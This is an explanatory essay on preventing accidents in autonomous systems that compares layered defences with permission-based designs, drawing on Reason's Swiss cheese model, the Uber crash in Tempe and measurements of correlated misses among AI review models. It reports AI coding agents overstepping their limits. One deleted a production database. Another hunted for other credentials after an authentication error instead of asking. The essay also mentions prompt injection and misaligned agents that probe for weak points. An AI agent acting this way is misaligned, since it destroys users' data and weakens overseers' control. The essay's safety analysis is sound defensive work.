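# Permission-based designs versus layered defences for preventing accidents in autonomous systems

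## What are layered defences and permission-based designs?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless trains and AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a command line or a database. These systems sometimes cause accidents, meaning serious harm that nobody responsible for the system intended. Engineers have two broad ways of preventing them.

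A layered defence, also called defence in depth, uses several safeguards against the same harm so that one can stop what another misses. Engineers expect each safeguard to fail occasionally. In a permission-based design, the designers specify which actions the system may take and build its environment to block all others. Anyone who wants to go beyond those permissions has to do so deliberately and leave a record.

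The two ideas come from different fields. "Defence in depth" is a military phrase that the nuclear industry adopted. The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known form in his work on organisational accidents, which arise from many failures spread through an organisation. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares defences to slices of Swiss cheese and attributes most harm to holes lining up across many slices. The permission rule comes from computing. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", a principle they credited to E. Glaser in 1965. Saltzer had already stated it in an earlier paper on the Multics operating system, reasoning that the designers of a large system will always consider some objects inadequately. Reason was writing about mistakes, chiefly medical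 ones, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder were concerned with people who read or change information without authority. Using their rule against accidents therefore extends it somewhat beyond its original purpose, although they did note that giving a program only the privileges its job requires also limits the damage from an accident or error.

### A database to clear

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, to clear the test database before the next round of tests. The test database holds dummy records that the team can safely delete, while the production database holds live customer records. The agent's credentials (an account name and password, or a token that serves the same purpose) give it access to both. If the agent clears the production database instead, that is an accident.

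Such mistakes are realistic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, the AI company behind the coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of an agent that honestly mistakes a shared resource for one that exists only for testing. Anthropic's internal incident log includes attempts to run migrations (changes to how a database is organised) against a production database. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental software company, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS had created the token that the agent used only to add and remove web domains, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*.

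A team that relies on layers might leave the agent's credentials as they are and put safeguards around the agent. The first could be a written instruction never to delete anything in production. The second could be a command filter, a program that compares the text of each command with a list of forbidden patterns and blocks any match. A second language model then checks whether the developer's request covers the proposed command. If the command passes that check, a human must approve it before it runs. The team also keeps backups, which don't prevent deletions but let it restore what it lost.

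Each of these safeguards has holes, which are conditions under which that layer fails to stop a hazard. The instruction fails if the agent believes it is working on the test database, because it then has no reason to think the instruction applies. The filter fails if the agent writes the deletion in a form that isn't on the list. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that this kind of text-matching rule covers the form of command the agent usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program.

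The second model can wrongly approve a command that clears a database, because the developer did ask the agent to clear one. Reviewing models are in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes one that checks each of the agent's actions in place of a human approver and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic examined the cases this model had missed and found that in most of them it had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

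Human approvers get tired. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code's users accept 93% of approval requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure by itself does not show that people let dangerous commands through, but someone who says yes that often may well stop reading the requests. Backups can also fail, because they may be out of date or accessible with the same credentials as the data.

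When every layer fails against the same event, the holes are aligned and the accident happens. The arrangement as a whole should be judged by its joint miss rate, which is the share of dangerous events that every layer misses. This rate can be much higher than the individual layers would suggest, because layers sometimes have a common cause of failure, meaning one fault or circumstance that makes several of them fail together. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives the example of a security system whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run off a single power supply. In the database example, if a configuration file lists the production address under the name "test", that wrong label can mislead the agent, the second model and the human approver at once.

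A team that relies on permissions would start with the credentials instead. An administrator gives the agent an account with rights only on the test database. The agent may delete anything in that database without asking anyone.

If the agent now makes the same mistake and sends its deletion to the production address, the database server looks up the account's rights, finds none that cover the request, and returns an error. The server is the enforcement point, the place outside the acting system where each action is checked before it takes effect. The wrong label in the configuration file does no harm, whether or not the agent knows which database it has reached, because the account has no rights at the mislabelled address.

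Sometimes there is a good reason to delete something in production, such as a batch of corrupted records. In a logged exception, a named person, perhaps the engineer in charge of that database, grants access for that one job, and a log records who allowed what and why. Saltzer and Schroeder define something close to this, the "prescript", a rule that a person must follow before gaining access, intended to prompt human judgement about whether the access is necessary. Lecturers at UT Austin teach students to ask two questions about any permission system for agents: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? For this agent, the account's permissions determine what it can touch, and the exception procedure determines when it must ask.

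Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish two forms of permission. An access control list belongs to an object and names those who may use it, while a capability is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object. The agent's database account uses an access control list. A token like the one at PocketOS is closer to a capability, and whoever holds it can use everything it gives access to, including things its owner didn't know it covered.

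A permission-based design can fail in two ways. First, if the administrator gives the agent's account rights on the wrong database, the server will carry out deletions there that it should have blocked. Second, a permitted action can itself do harm. If a colleague has left the only copy of some results in the test database, the server will let the agent delete them.

### Three separate choices

Choosing between the two designs involves at least three decisions that a designer can make separately, though people often talk about it as a single decision.

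Designs differ in how many safeguards they use and in how they treat an action that nobody foresaw. A blocklist forbids the actions it names and allows all others, including unforeseen ones, while an allowlist permits only the actions it names. The same software can use both. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, has allow rules, deny rules, and "ask" rules that make the program wait for a person. It applies the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule.

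Checks also differ in whether they sit inside or outside the acting system. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code program enforces the permission rules, whereas instructions to the model only shape what the model tries to do. Outside checks vary in how separate they are from the acting system. A table from the University of Vermont distinguishes Claude Code's permission rules, which run within the agent's own program, from its sandbox, which limits the files that commands can reach. The operating system enforces those limits whatever the command does. A database server on another machine is more separate still.

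The safeguards in the database example fall out as follows.

| Safeguard | What happens to an action nobody foresaw | Where the safeguard operates |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Depends on the acting model | Inside the acting model |
| Command filter with a blocklist | Goes ahead | In the agent's program, outside the model |
| Second model | Depends on the reviewing model's judgement | Outside the acting model |
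| Human approver | Depends on the person's judgement | Outside the agent |
| Backups | Goes ahead, and the team repairs the damage | Outside the agent |
| Credentials for the test database only | The server refuses it | At the database server |

Mixing up these choices can leave a team with less protection than it thinks it has. For example, the instruction "you may work only on the test database" has the form of an allowlist, so a team might describe it as a permission. But it operates inside the model, so if the model misjudges which database it has reached, nothing blocks the command. A team might also mistake a command filter for a firm boundary because it operates outside the model, but a filter that uses a blocklist still lets through any command that isn't on the list.

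A full permission-based design needs an allowlist, an enforcement point outside the acting system, and a record of exceptions. It can be combined with any number of other safeguards. For example, a team could give the agent credentials for only the test database and still keep the human approver and the backups, which would be wise for many teams.

### Accidents and attacks

In an accident, nobody responsible for the system wants the harm, whereas an attacker works to cause it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, makes this distinction for coding agents in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He separates accidental damage, such as an agent clearing a production database, from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. He worries more about prompt injection.

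Anthropic gives a finer breakdown, with four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, pursuing the user's goal by means the user would not have approved. It may make an honest mistake about how far an action's effects will reach. It may be following planted instructions. Or the model may be misaligned, pursuing a goal of its own. Overeagerness and honest mistakes lead to accidents, while planted instructions are an attack. Misalignment is harder to classify because the harm counts as an accident if no person wanted it, but a misaligned model might search for weak points as an attacker would.

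Layered defences can perform very differently against accidents and adversaries. OscarD points out that an intelligent adversary can probe all the layers and target the weakest point of each, which a natural threat cannot do. An honest mistake meets whatever holes happen to be open at the time, and if different layers have holes in different places, there is a good chance that one of them will stop it. The same layers may do badly against somebody who has studied them, so a joint miss rate measured on accidents gives little idea of how a defence would do under attack. OscarD concludes that one highly secure layer can be better than many weaker ones against a capable enough adversary. That may well be right, but it does not show that weak layers are a poor choice for guarding against mistakes.

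Motive matters less in a permission-based design. Credentials that open only the test database limit the damage to that database, whether the agent makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. This is roughly why Willison, who has attacks in mind, wants to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. But an attacker can also target the permissions, by stealing a broader credential or deceiving the person who grants exceptions, so the enforcement point has to meet a higher standard than it would for accidents alone. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that safeguards a user can deliberately bypass are often essential for reducing accidents but ill-advised for preventing a systematic attack.

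AI agents blur the line between accidents and attacks somewhat, because they can respond to a refusal by trying something else. Anthropic describes an agent that met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Any damage would have been an accident by the definition above, since nobody meant harm, but the agent was doing part of what an attacker does. For the team with the database, an account limited to the test database therefore offers less protection than it appears to if the agent can read a file containing a production password.

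## How does an accident get through several layers of defence?

In the database example, one wrong label in a configuration file could mislead the agent, the second model and the human approver. That label might have been in the file for months without causing harm. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, an old weakness like this combines with a new mistake to cause an accident.

### Active failures and latent conditions

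Reason attributes the holes in defences to active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a slip, a mistake or a broken rule, and it usually weakens the defences only briefly. A latent condition is a weakness created by the earlier decisions of designers, builders, managers or procedure writers, and it can lie dormant for years. Some latent conditions are lasting holes, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. Others, such as short staffing, make active failures more likely. Reason thinks nearly all adverse events involve both. In the database case, the wrong label and the credentials that give more access than the job needs are latent conditions. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading commits an active failure.

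The holes also open, close and shift all the time, so they may line up only for a moment. Reason therefore advises finding and repairing latent conditions in advance, since the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee. He compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many people swat, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace Reason's Swiss cheese model to an evening in 1987, when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes and Reason put holes in them. In the version Reason published in 1990, only the last plane stood for defences. The others stood for parts of an organisation: senior decision-makers, line managers, the preconditions for work (such as equipment and training), and the work itself. By 1997 all the slices were defences, and a triangle beneath them showed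 how the organisation and the workplace produced the holes. The 2000 version, written for doctors, kept the slices but dropped the triangle. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air safety investigation bureau, had suggested its cheese image.

Reason first wrote of latent "errors" and "failures", but Wreathall persuaded him to call them latent "conditions", because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake.

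The best-known version, the Swiss cheese model, also explains the least. It suggests that investigators should find several failures behind most serious accidents in a well-defended system, some of them much older than the accident. But it doesn't specify how many slices a system has, what counts as a hole in one, or why the holes should line up.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, which had been driving for about 19 minutes with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, set out what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

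The first layer, the driving software, detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 45 mph and was still more than 100 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software kept changing its classification and treated her as a new object each time. It therefore lost the record of her earlier movement and could not work out that a collision was likely. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that Uber's engineers had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

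Emergency braking should have been the next defence. The software identified the woman as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her by braking safely. Hard braking could still have made the impact less severe, but Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when a crash was already unavoidable. The NTSB found that this design relied on the operator to step in instead. IEEE Spectrum reports that a feature called "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had added to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, held back the car's response at this point.

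The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had switched both off while its own system was driving, because the Volvo's radars might have interfered with Uber's sensors. The NTSB concluded that Uber had "removed a layer of safety redundancy", since it had not replaced all of their functions.

The operator was the last remaining defence. As the car approached the woman, the operator was looking down towards her phone, near the bottom of the centre console. She looked back at the road about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was about a third of a metre from the woman. It hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

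The NTSB found that contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the actions of the pedestrian, who had taken drugs that can impair judgement and crossed outside a crosswalk.

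The crash fits Reason's main expectation well, because several defences failed and most of the failures existed before the trip. It fits the idea of moving holes less well, because the software's blind spot, the braking rule and the disabled Volvo system were present whenever the car drove itself on a public road. Only the operator's lapses in attention came and went from minute to minute. The car appeared to have four layers of defence, but it may have had only one it could count on against someone crossing in the middle of a block, and a glance at a phone was enough to remove it. A risk assessment that checked each safeguard against this hazard might have exposed the problem before anyone was hurt.

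### What counts as a hole?

Reason's two categories, active failures and latent conditions, don't quite suit the software at Tempe. Its misclassification lasted only seconds and happened at the point of contact with the danger, as an active failure does. But no person committed it, and it resulted from a much earlier design decision, so it also resembles a latent condition. The second description seems more useful for an autonomous system because it directs attention to the design, which engineers can change, though an investigator could defend either one.

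Larouzee and Le Coze report other researchers' objection that the model offers no tools for applying slices and holes to a real situation, so practitioners have to supply their own interpretation.

Perneger's 2005 survey, *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, gives some idea of how far those interpretations differ. He showed people the drawing from 2000 with its labels hidden and asked them to tick every statement they agreed with about what its parts meant. He recruited them at a conference on quality in health care and through related websites, and analysed only the answers of the 85 who called themselves very or quite familiar with the model.

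| Statement compatible with the model | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm | 71.8% |
| A hole is a weakness in defences against error | 63.5% |
| A hole is a latent error | 32.9% |
| A hole is an unsafe act | 20.0% |
| The arrow is the path from hazard to patient harm | 48.2% |
| An active error appears as one of the holes | 30.6% |
| Plugging a hole makes the system safer | 89.4% |
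| Adding a slice makes the system safer | 31.8% |

On average, the respondents gave 15.3 "correct" answers out of 23 (66.5%), compared with 11.5 expected from guessing. This score somewhat overstates how well they understood the model, because Perneger also gave credit for leaving a wrong statement unticked. There were 12 wrong statements, so somebody who ticked nothing would have scored 12. The average respondent ticked 5.3 of the 11 statements that fit the model. People who called themselves very familiar with the model did no better than those who were quite familiar with it.

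The survey is limited because its respondents were self-selected, its questionnaire had not been validated, and Perneger judged the answers by his own reading of the model. Some of the disagreement may also be reasonable, since a person who understood the drawing could still decline to tick "adding a slice" because they doubted that one more safeguard would help. Even so, a team whose members all say "Swiss cheese" should probably not assume that they mean the same thing. If only three in ten place an active error among the holes, a discussion about "closing the holes" could easily leave out the operator's phone.

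### Chains, chance and necessary causes

Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, call the Swiss Cheese Model the most popular model of how accidents happen and describe a dispute over whether it is still workable. Critics find it sequential and oversimplified. Supporters reply that it already embodies systems theory, the view that one has to study how the parts of a system interact.

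Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher who explains accidents as failures of control, is among the harshest critics of the Swiss cheese model. In a passage from 2011 that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she calls it another version of the domino theory, which the safety writer H. W. Heinrich put forward in 1931. Heinrich pictured an injury as the last in a row of dominoes, each knocked over by the one before it. Leveson adds that the Swiss cheese model assumes the barriers are independent, treats the alignment of their holes as partly random, and ignores underlying causes other than a lack of barriers. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, objects that the model encourages people to improve a system one component at a time and lose sight of the whole.

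Andrew Hopkins, of the Australian National University, answers both of them in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023). He argues that Reason's model differs from a row of dominoes, in which the fall of the first piece is sufficient to bring down the last. In the model, when one barrier fails, the next will normally hold, and an accident happens only if every barrier fails. Each failure is therefore necessary for the accident, but no single failure is sufficient. Hopkins also rejects the charge that Reason traces every accident to a front-line worker's error. The crews of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia committed no unsafe act that contributed to their deaths, and the model can represent both accidents through management decisions made before launch.

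Hopkins has the stronger argument about the dominoes, because the holes at Tempe did not cause one another in sequence. Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's braking did not make the operator look at her phone, and both her inattention and the software's failure were necessary for the crash.

Leveson's charge that the model treats accidents as a matter of chance is harder to settle. It goes against what Reason himself wrote, which was that mishaps are "far from being random" and tend to recur in patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. But the reading is understandable, since Perneger, who does not oppose the model, also describes the holes as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance. A picture of holes that constantly shift and "momentarily line up" encourages people to think of an accident as bad luck, though luck played a fairly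 small part at Tempe.

Leveson's criticism is strongest on the question of independence. If barriers were independent and each seldom failed, all of them would fail together only very rarely. Hopkins concedes that they often aren't independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he says this is not the model's fault. That is rather too lenient, because nothing in the 2000 drawing connects one slice to another, so a person who learns only the drawing gets no warning about common causes. The 1997 version is much better in this respect because it shows organisational decisions affecting several defences. Reason's own example of an active failure also involves a common cause, since the same few operators at Chernobyl opened holes in several defences by switching off one safety system after another.

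Dekker also objects to working backwards from an accident at all. He argues that the past does not fully determine the future and that hindsight distorts an investigator's judgement. Hopkins accepts that hindsight is dangerous for assigning blame, but thinks it helps with prevention, because investigators don't need to predict the next accident. They only need to find something that would have stopped the last one and that somebody could have controlled.

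This qualification about control matters because every accident has endless necessary causes. Hopkins notes that a worker who had stayed at home would not have been injured at work. The further investigators go back into an organisation, the more causes they will find, and some have gone too far. In *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) complained of a "tenacious and dogmatic search for latent conditions" in transport investigations, and thought that ordinary human error might have been the main factor in some cases. Reason had already written in 1997 that the pendulum may have swung too far towards causes remote from the event. The NTSB avoided this at Tempe by naming the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing ones, though a follower of Reason might have put them in the opposite order.

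Both sides in this dispute have a stake in it. Hopkins wrote his essay for a volume in Reason's honour. Larouzee and Le Coze, who also defend the model, suggest that some critics had rival methods to promote, and they point out that Reason co-directed a consultancy that sold safety work to companies such as British Airways. We can't tell from these interests which arguments are right, but they may explain why both sides tend to exaggerate their differences. Hopkins thinks Leveson's approach is very similar to Reason's.

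Reason claimed less for the model than many of its users have. In 2006 he reviewed it for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, with co-authors including Erik Hollnagel, who in 2004 had classified the model as "complex linear", meaning that it explains an accident by adding up latent conditions and unsafe acts. In a passage quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason and his co-authors admitted that standard scientific methods could not refute the model, but said "it was never intended to be a scientific model on that level." In 2008 Reason wrote that he still thought of it as a systemic model, and that its practical usefulness mattered more than whether it was the one right view of accidents.

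This is a fair defence, but it limits the picture's uses. Investigators can use it as a reminder to look past the last person who made a mistake, but engineers cannot use it to show that a system is safe, because a picture that fits every accident after the event gives no estimate of how likely the next one is.

### When safeguards get in each other's way

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices are themselves parts of the system. Each new one adds interactions with the existing parts, including some that nobody has foreseen, and in a sufficiently complex system those interactions can cause accidents. The Swiss cheese model omits these interactions, so adding a slice can only make the system safer, because a hazard then has one more barrier to pass and the other slices stay the same.

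The Tempe crash offers two small-scale examples. The Volvo's emergency braking and Uber's driving system both existed to prevent collisions, but Uber switched the Volvo's system off because the radar of one might have disturbed the sensors of the other. Action suppression was also a precaution. The engineers wanted to prevent needless manoeuvres such as sudden hard braking for an obstacle that isn't there, which can be dangerous, but suppression also weakened the response to real obstacles.

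Good performance by the first layer, the driving software, may also weaken the last layer, the human operator. An operator who has watched the software drive correctly for many hours has less and less reason to feel that her attention matters.

*Hot cheese*, a later revision of the model, attributes the original's growing use to a clear and memorable metaphor, but repeats the criticism that the original gives a static portrait of complex systems. The revision aims to be just as memorable while portraying the layers of defence more realistically. That aim is sensible because Perrow's objection concerns how the layers affect each other, which a drawing of fixed, separate slices cannot show.

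In 1988, two years before he published the first version of the drawing, Reason proposed that a more complex system can contain more latent conditions, which he then called "resident pathogens". Larouzee and Le Coze report that he also proposed that a simple system with poor defences is more vulnerable to them than a complex one with good defences. On that view, extra safeguards can be worth the complexity they add. Perrow's argument is a reason to check what each new safeguard will disturb and what people will stop doing once they have it.

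Engineers can sometimes resolve such conflicts and keep both safeguards. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving, so the interference between the two systems was evidently solvable. The NTSB found that this change reduced the risk of testing on public roads.

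## How much safety does each extra layer add?

Leveson's criticism of the Swiss cheese model was strongest on independence, and the value of an extra layer depends very heavily on it.

### The multiplication rule

Suppose three layers each miss one dangerous event in ten and fail independently. Of every 1,000 dangerous events, the first layer misses 100, the second misses 10 of those, and the third misses one of those 10. A fourth layer of the same quality would cut the combined miss rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

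How much a stack of mediocre safeguards helps depends on how often they fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion, but if they always fail on the same occasions, they fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add nothing.

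Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Two layers fail independently if the second is as good at catching the dangerous events the first missed as it is at catching dangerous events in general. This condition is hard to meet, because the events that get past the first layer may well be harder to catch.

Now suppose that a common cause, such as the wrong label in the configuration file, defeats all three layers in 2% of dangerous events, and that they fail independently in the other 98%. The joint miss rate becomes

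0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098,

or about 21 in 1,000. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 20 in 1,000. The team would do much better to find half of the wrong labels, which would bring the rate down to about 11 in 1,000 without any new layer.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. Each layer would miss 11.8% of dangerous events (the 2% plus a tenth of the rest), and a team that multiplied those figures would expect all the layers to miss the same event in 1.6 of every 1,000 cases. The true rate is about thirteen times as high.

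Safety engineers commonly describe this kind of dependence with the beta factor. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines it as the conditional probability that a common cause disables the other channels too. In the example, 2 of every 11.8 misses by a given layer come from the common cause, so the beta factor is about 17%. Adding more similar layers can't reduce the joint miss rate below about 17% of one layer's miss rate.

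### Independently written programs

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the computer runs all the versions at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310's flap controls and Sweden's railway signalling have used this method with two programs. The railway signals turn red if the programs disagree.

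John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption behind this method in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which earlier users had debugged, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

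The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct answers in more than 99.9% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. If they had failed independently, the failure rates Knight and Leveson report would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

A program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, so bad habits learned at the same university cannot explain all the shared failures. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson attributed these errors to gaps in the students' understanding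 rather than to the specification. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the shared errors.

In the experiment, students wrote small programs of 327 to 1,004 lines for a single problem, so we can't apply its tenfold ratio to other systems. Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complaining of inaccurate statements about their work. Their original conclusion was fairly careful. They said that a system with several versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but did not say that the method never works.

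A recent repeat of the experiment with AI agents supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200-case screen. On a million test cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures involved hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

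Voting still helped a lot. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than two-thirds of the groups had no failures at all. But their figures imply that if the programs had been independent, as the multiplication rule assumes, the average would have been less than one failure per group.

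Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical systems need. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

### Why hard cases are enough

The students' programs failed together even though the students did not copy from one another. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that this can happen without any contact between programmers, simply because some cases are harder than others.

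Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given job. Let θ(x) be the share of them that would fail on input x, so that θ is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. If we pick two of these programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The multiplication rule gives only the first term, (average of θ)², and leaves out the variance. The variance is zero only if every input that comes up is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Whenever difficulty varies, independently chosen programs fail together more often than the rule predicts.

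They illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, equally likely one. Each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

The gap is small in that example because the two conditions are similar, but it can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose two layers never miss the easy 99% of dangerous events, but each independently misses half of the remaining 1%. Each layer misses 0.5% of events overall, so multiplying those rates gives 0.0025% as the share that both miss. The true share is 0.25%, a hundred times as much.

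Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they calculated the effect for patterns they considered reasonable. In one pattern, an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If such programs failed independently, five of them voting together would fail on fewer than one input in a billion, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it would take seventeen programs to get below that rate.

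How to reduce joint failures in a layered defence depends on whether they come from a common cause or from hard cases. A team can often remove a common cause, for example by correcting a wrong label or giving an alarm its own power supply. Hard cases will remain hard for any layer that works in the same way, so the team needs a layer that fails on different cases.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same mathematics to AI models that write software and AI models that check it, with a focus on security. The chance that a flaw escapes both the writer and the checker is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance, which measures how far they tend to fail in the same situations. A checker's failures may therefore be independent of one writer's failures but strongly correlated with another's.

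Ghanem argues that organisational separation is no longer a good proxy for independence. A standard for verifying software defines an independent checker as one that is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies could meet that definition while licensing the same AI model and so sharing its blind spots. He adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine either, and many approval screens show the verdict first.

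### Layers made of people

So far we have assumed that adding a layer does not change how well the others work. This is reasonable when the layers are programs that run separately, but it can be badly wrong when they are people.

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear plants. Scott Sagan argued in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could mean less security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists the three mechanisms Sagan proposed: common-mode error, a shared failure of the kind discussed above; social shirking, in which people do less because they expect somebody else to do it; and overcompensation, in which people who feel well protected take more risks.

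Shirking and overcompensation, which Sagan described in the context of security, can also occur without an attacker. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, credits him with showing that guards are unlike redundant machine parts, because they affect one another's performance. Bunn thinks the problem arises in virtually any system where someone must decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

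In a made-up example, a developer working alone to review an agent's commands misses 10% of the dangerous ones. Her team then adds a model that checks the commands first and misses 20% of the dangerous ones. If she stays as careful as before and her misses are independent of the model's, together they miss 2%. But if she comes to trust the model and misses 60% of the dangerous commands that reach her, together they miss 12%, which is more than she missed alone.

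We need observations of real teams to know whether people relax this much. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system as the number of guards rose, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The simulation shows that a mechanism could have this effect under the modeller's assumptions, but we can't learn from it how common the effect is. A team that adds a reviewer should therefore measure how well the existing reviewers perform afterwards, rather than assume their old miss rates still apply.

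### Checks on an AI agent's actions

In October 2026, Yang published measurements of how often the kinds of checks that developers place around AI agents fail together. He used 1,119 written examples of actions an agent might propose, each labelled "allow", "warn" or "block". The checks should have blocked 560 of them. These included destructive commands and actions an attacker might want, such as copying out private data, so the study covers attacks as well as accidents.

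Yang tested five layers. One was a set of 174 rules, each a text pattern that the software compared with the proposed action. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from Anthropic. Each judge could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human.

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that they should have blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and Opus together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Replacing Haiku with the slightly less accurate rules would therefore have cut the joint miss rate by about three-quarters.

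Yang expresses such results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each missing at the stack's average rate, that would produce the joint miss rate he observed:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, so g is 59/560 and

n = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = 1.32.

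Two independent judges would score 2, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. The rules and Opus score 2.06. The lowest possible score is 1 when the layers are equally accurate and higher when they aren't, because a stack can't miss more often than its best layer does alone. A stack's score should therefore be compared with its own minimum.

Those figures count a referral to a human as a catch. The table uses Yang's stricter count, in which a referral is a miss because nothing has yet stopped the action.

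| Stack | Missed by every layer (of 560) | Joint miss rate | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 9.5% | 1.22 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 6.3% | 1.32 |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 32 | 5.7% | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 19 | 3.4% | 1.65 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 2.5% | 2.03 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 1.3% | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 0.4% | 2.77 |

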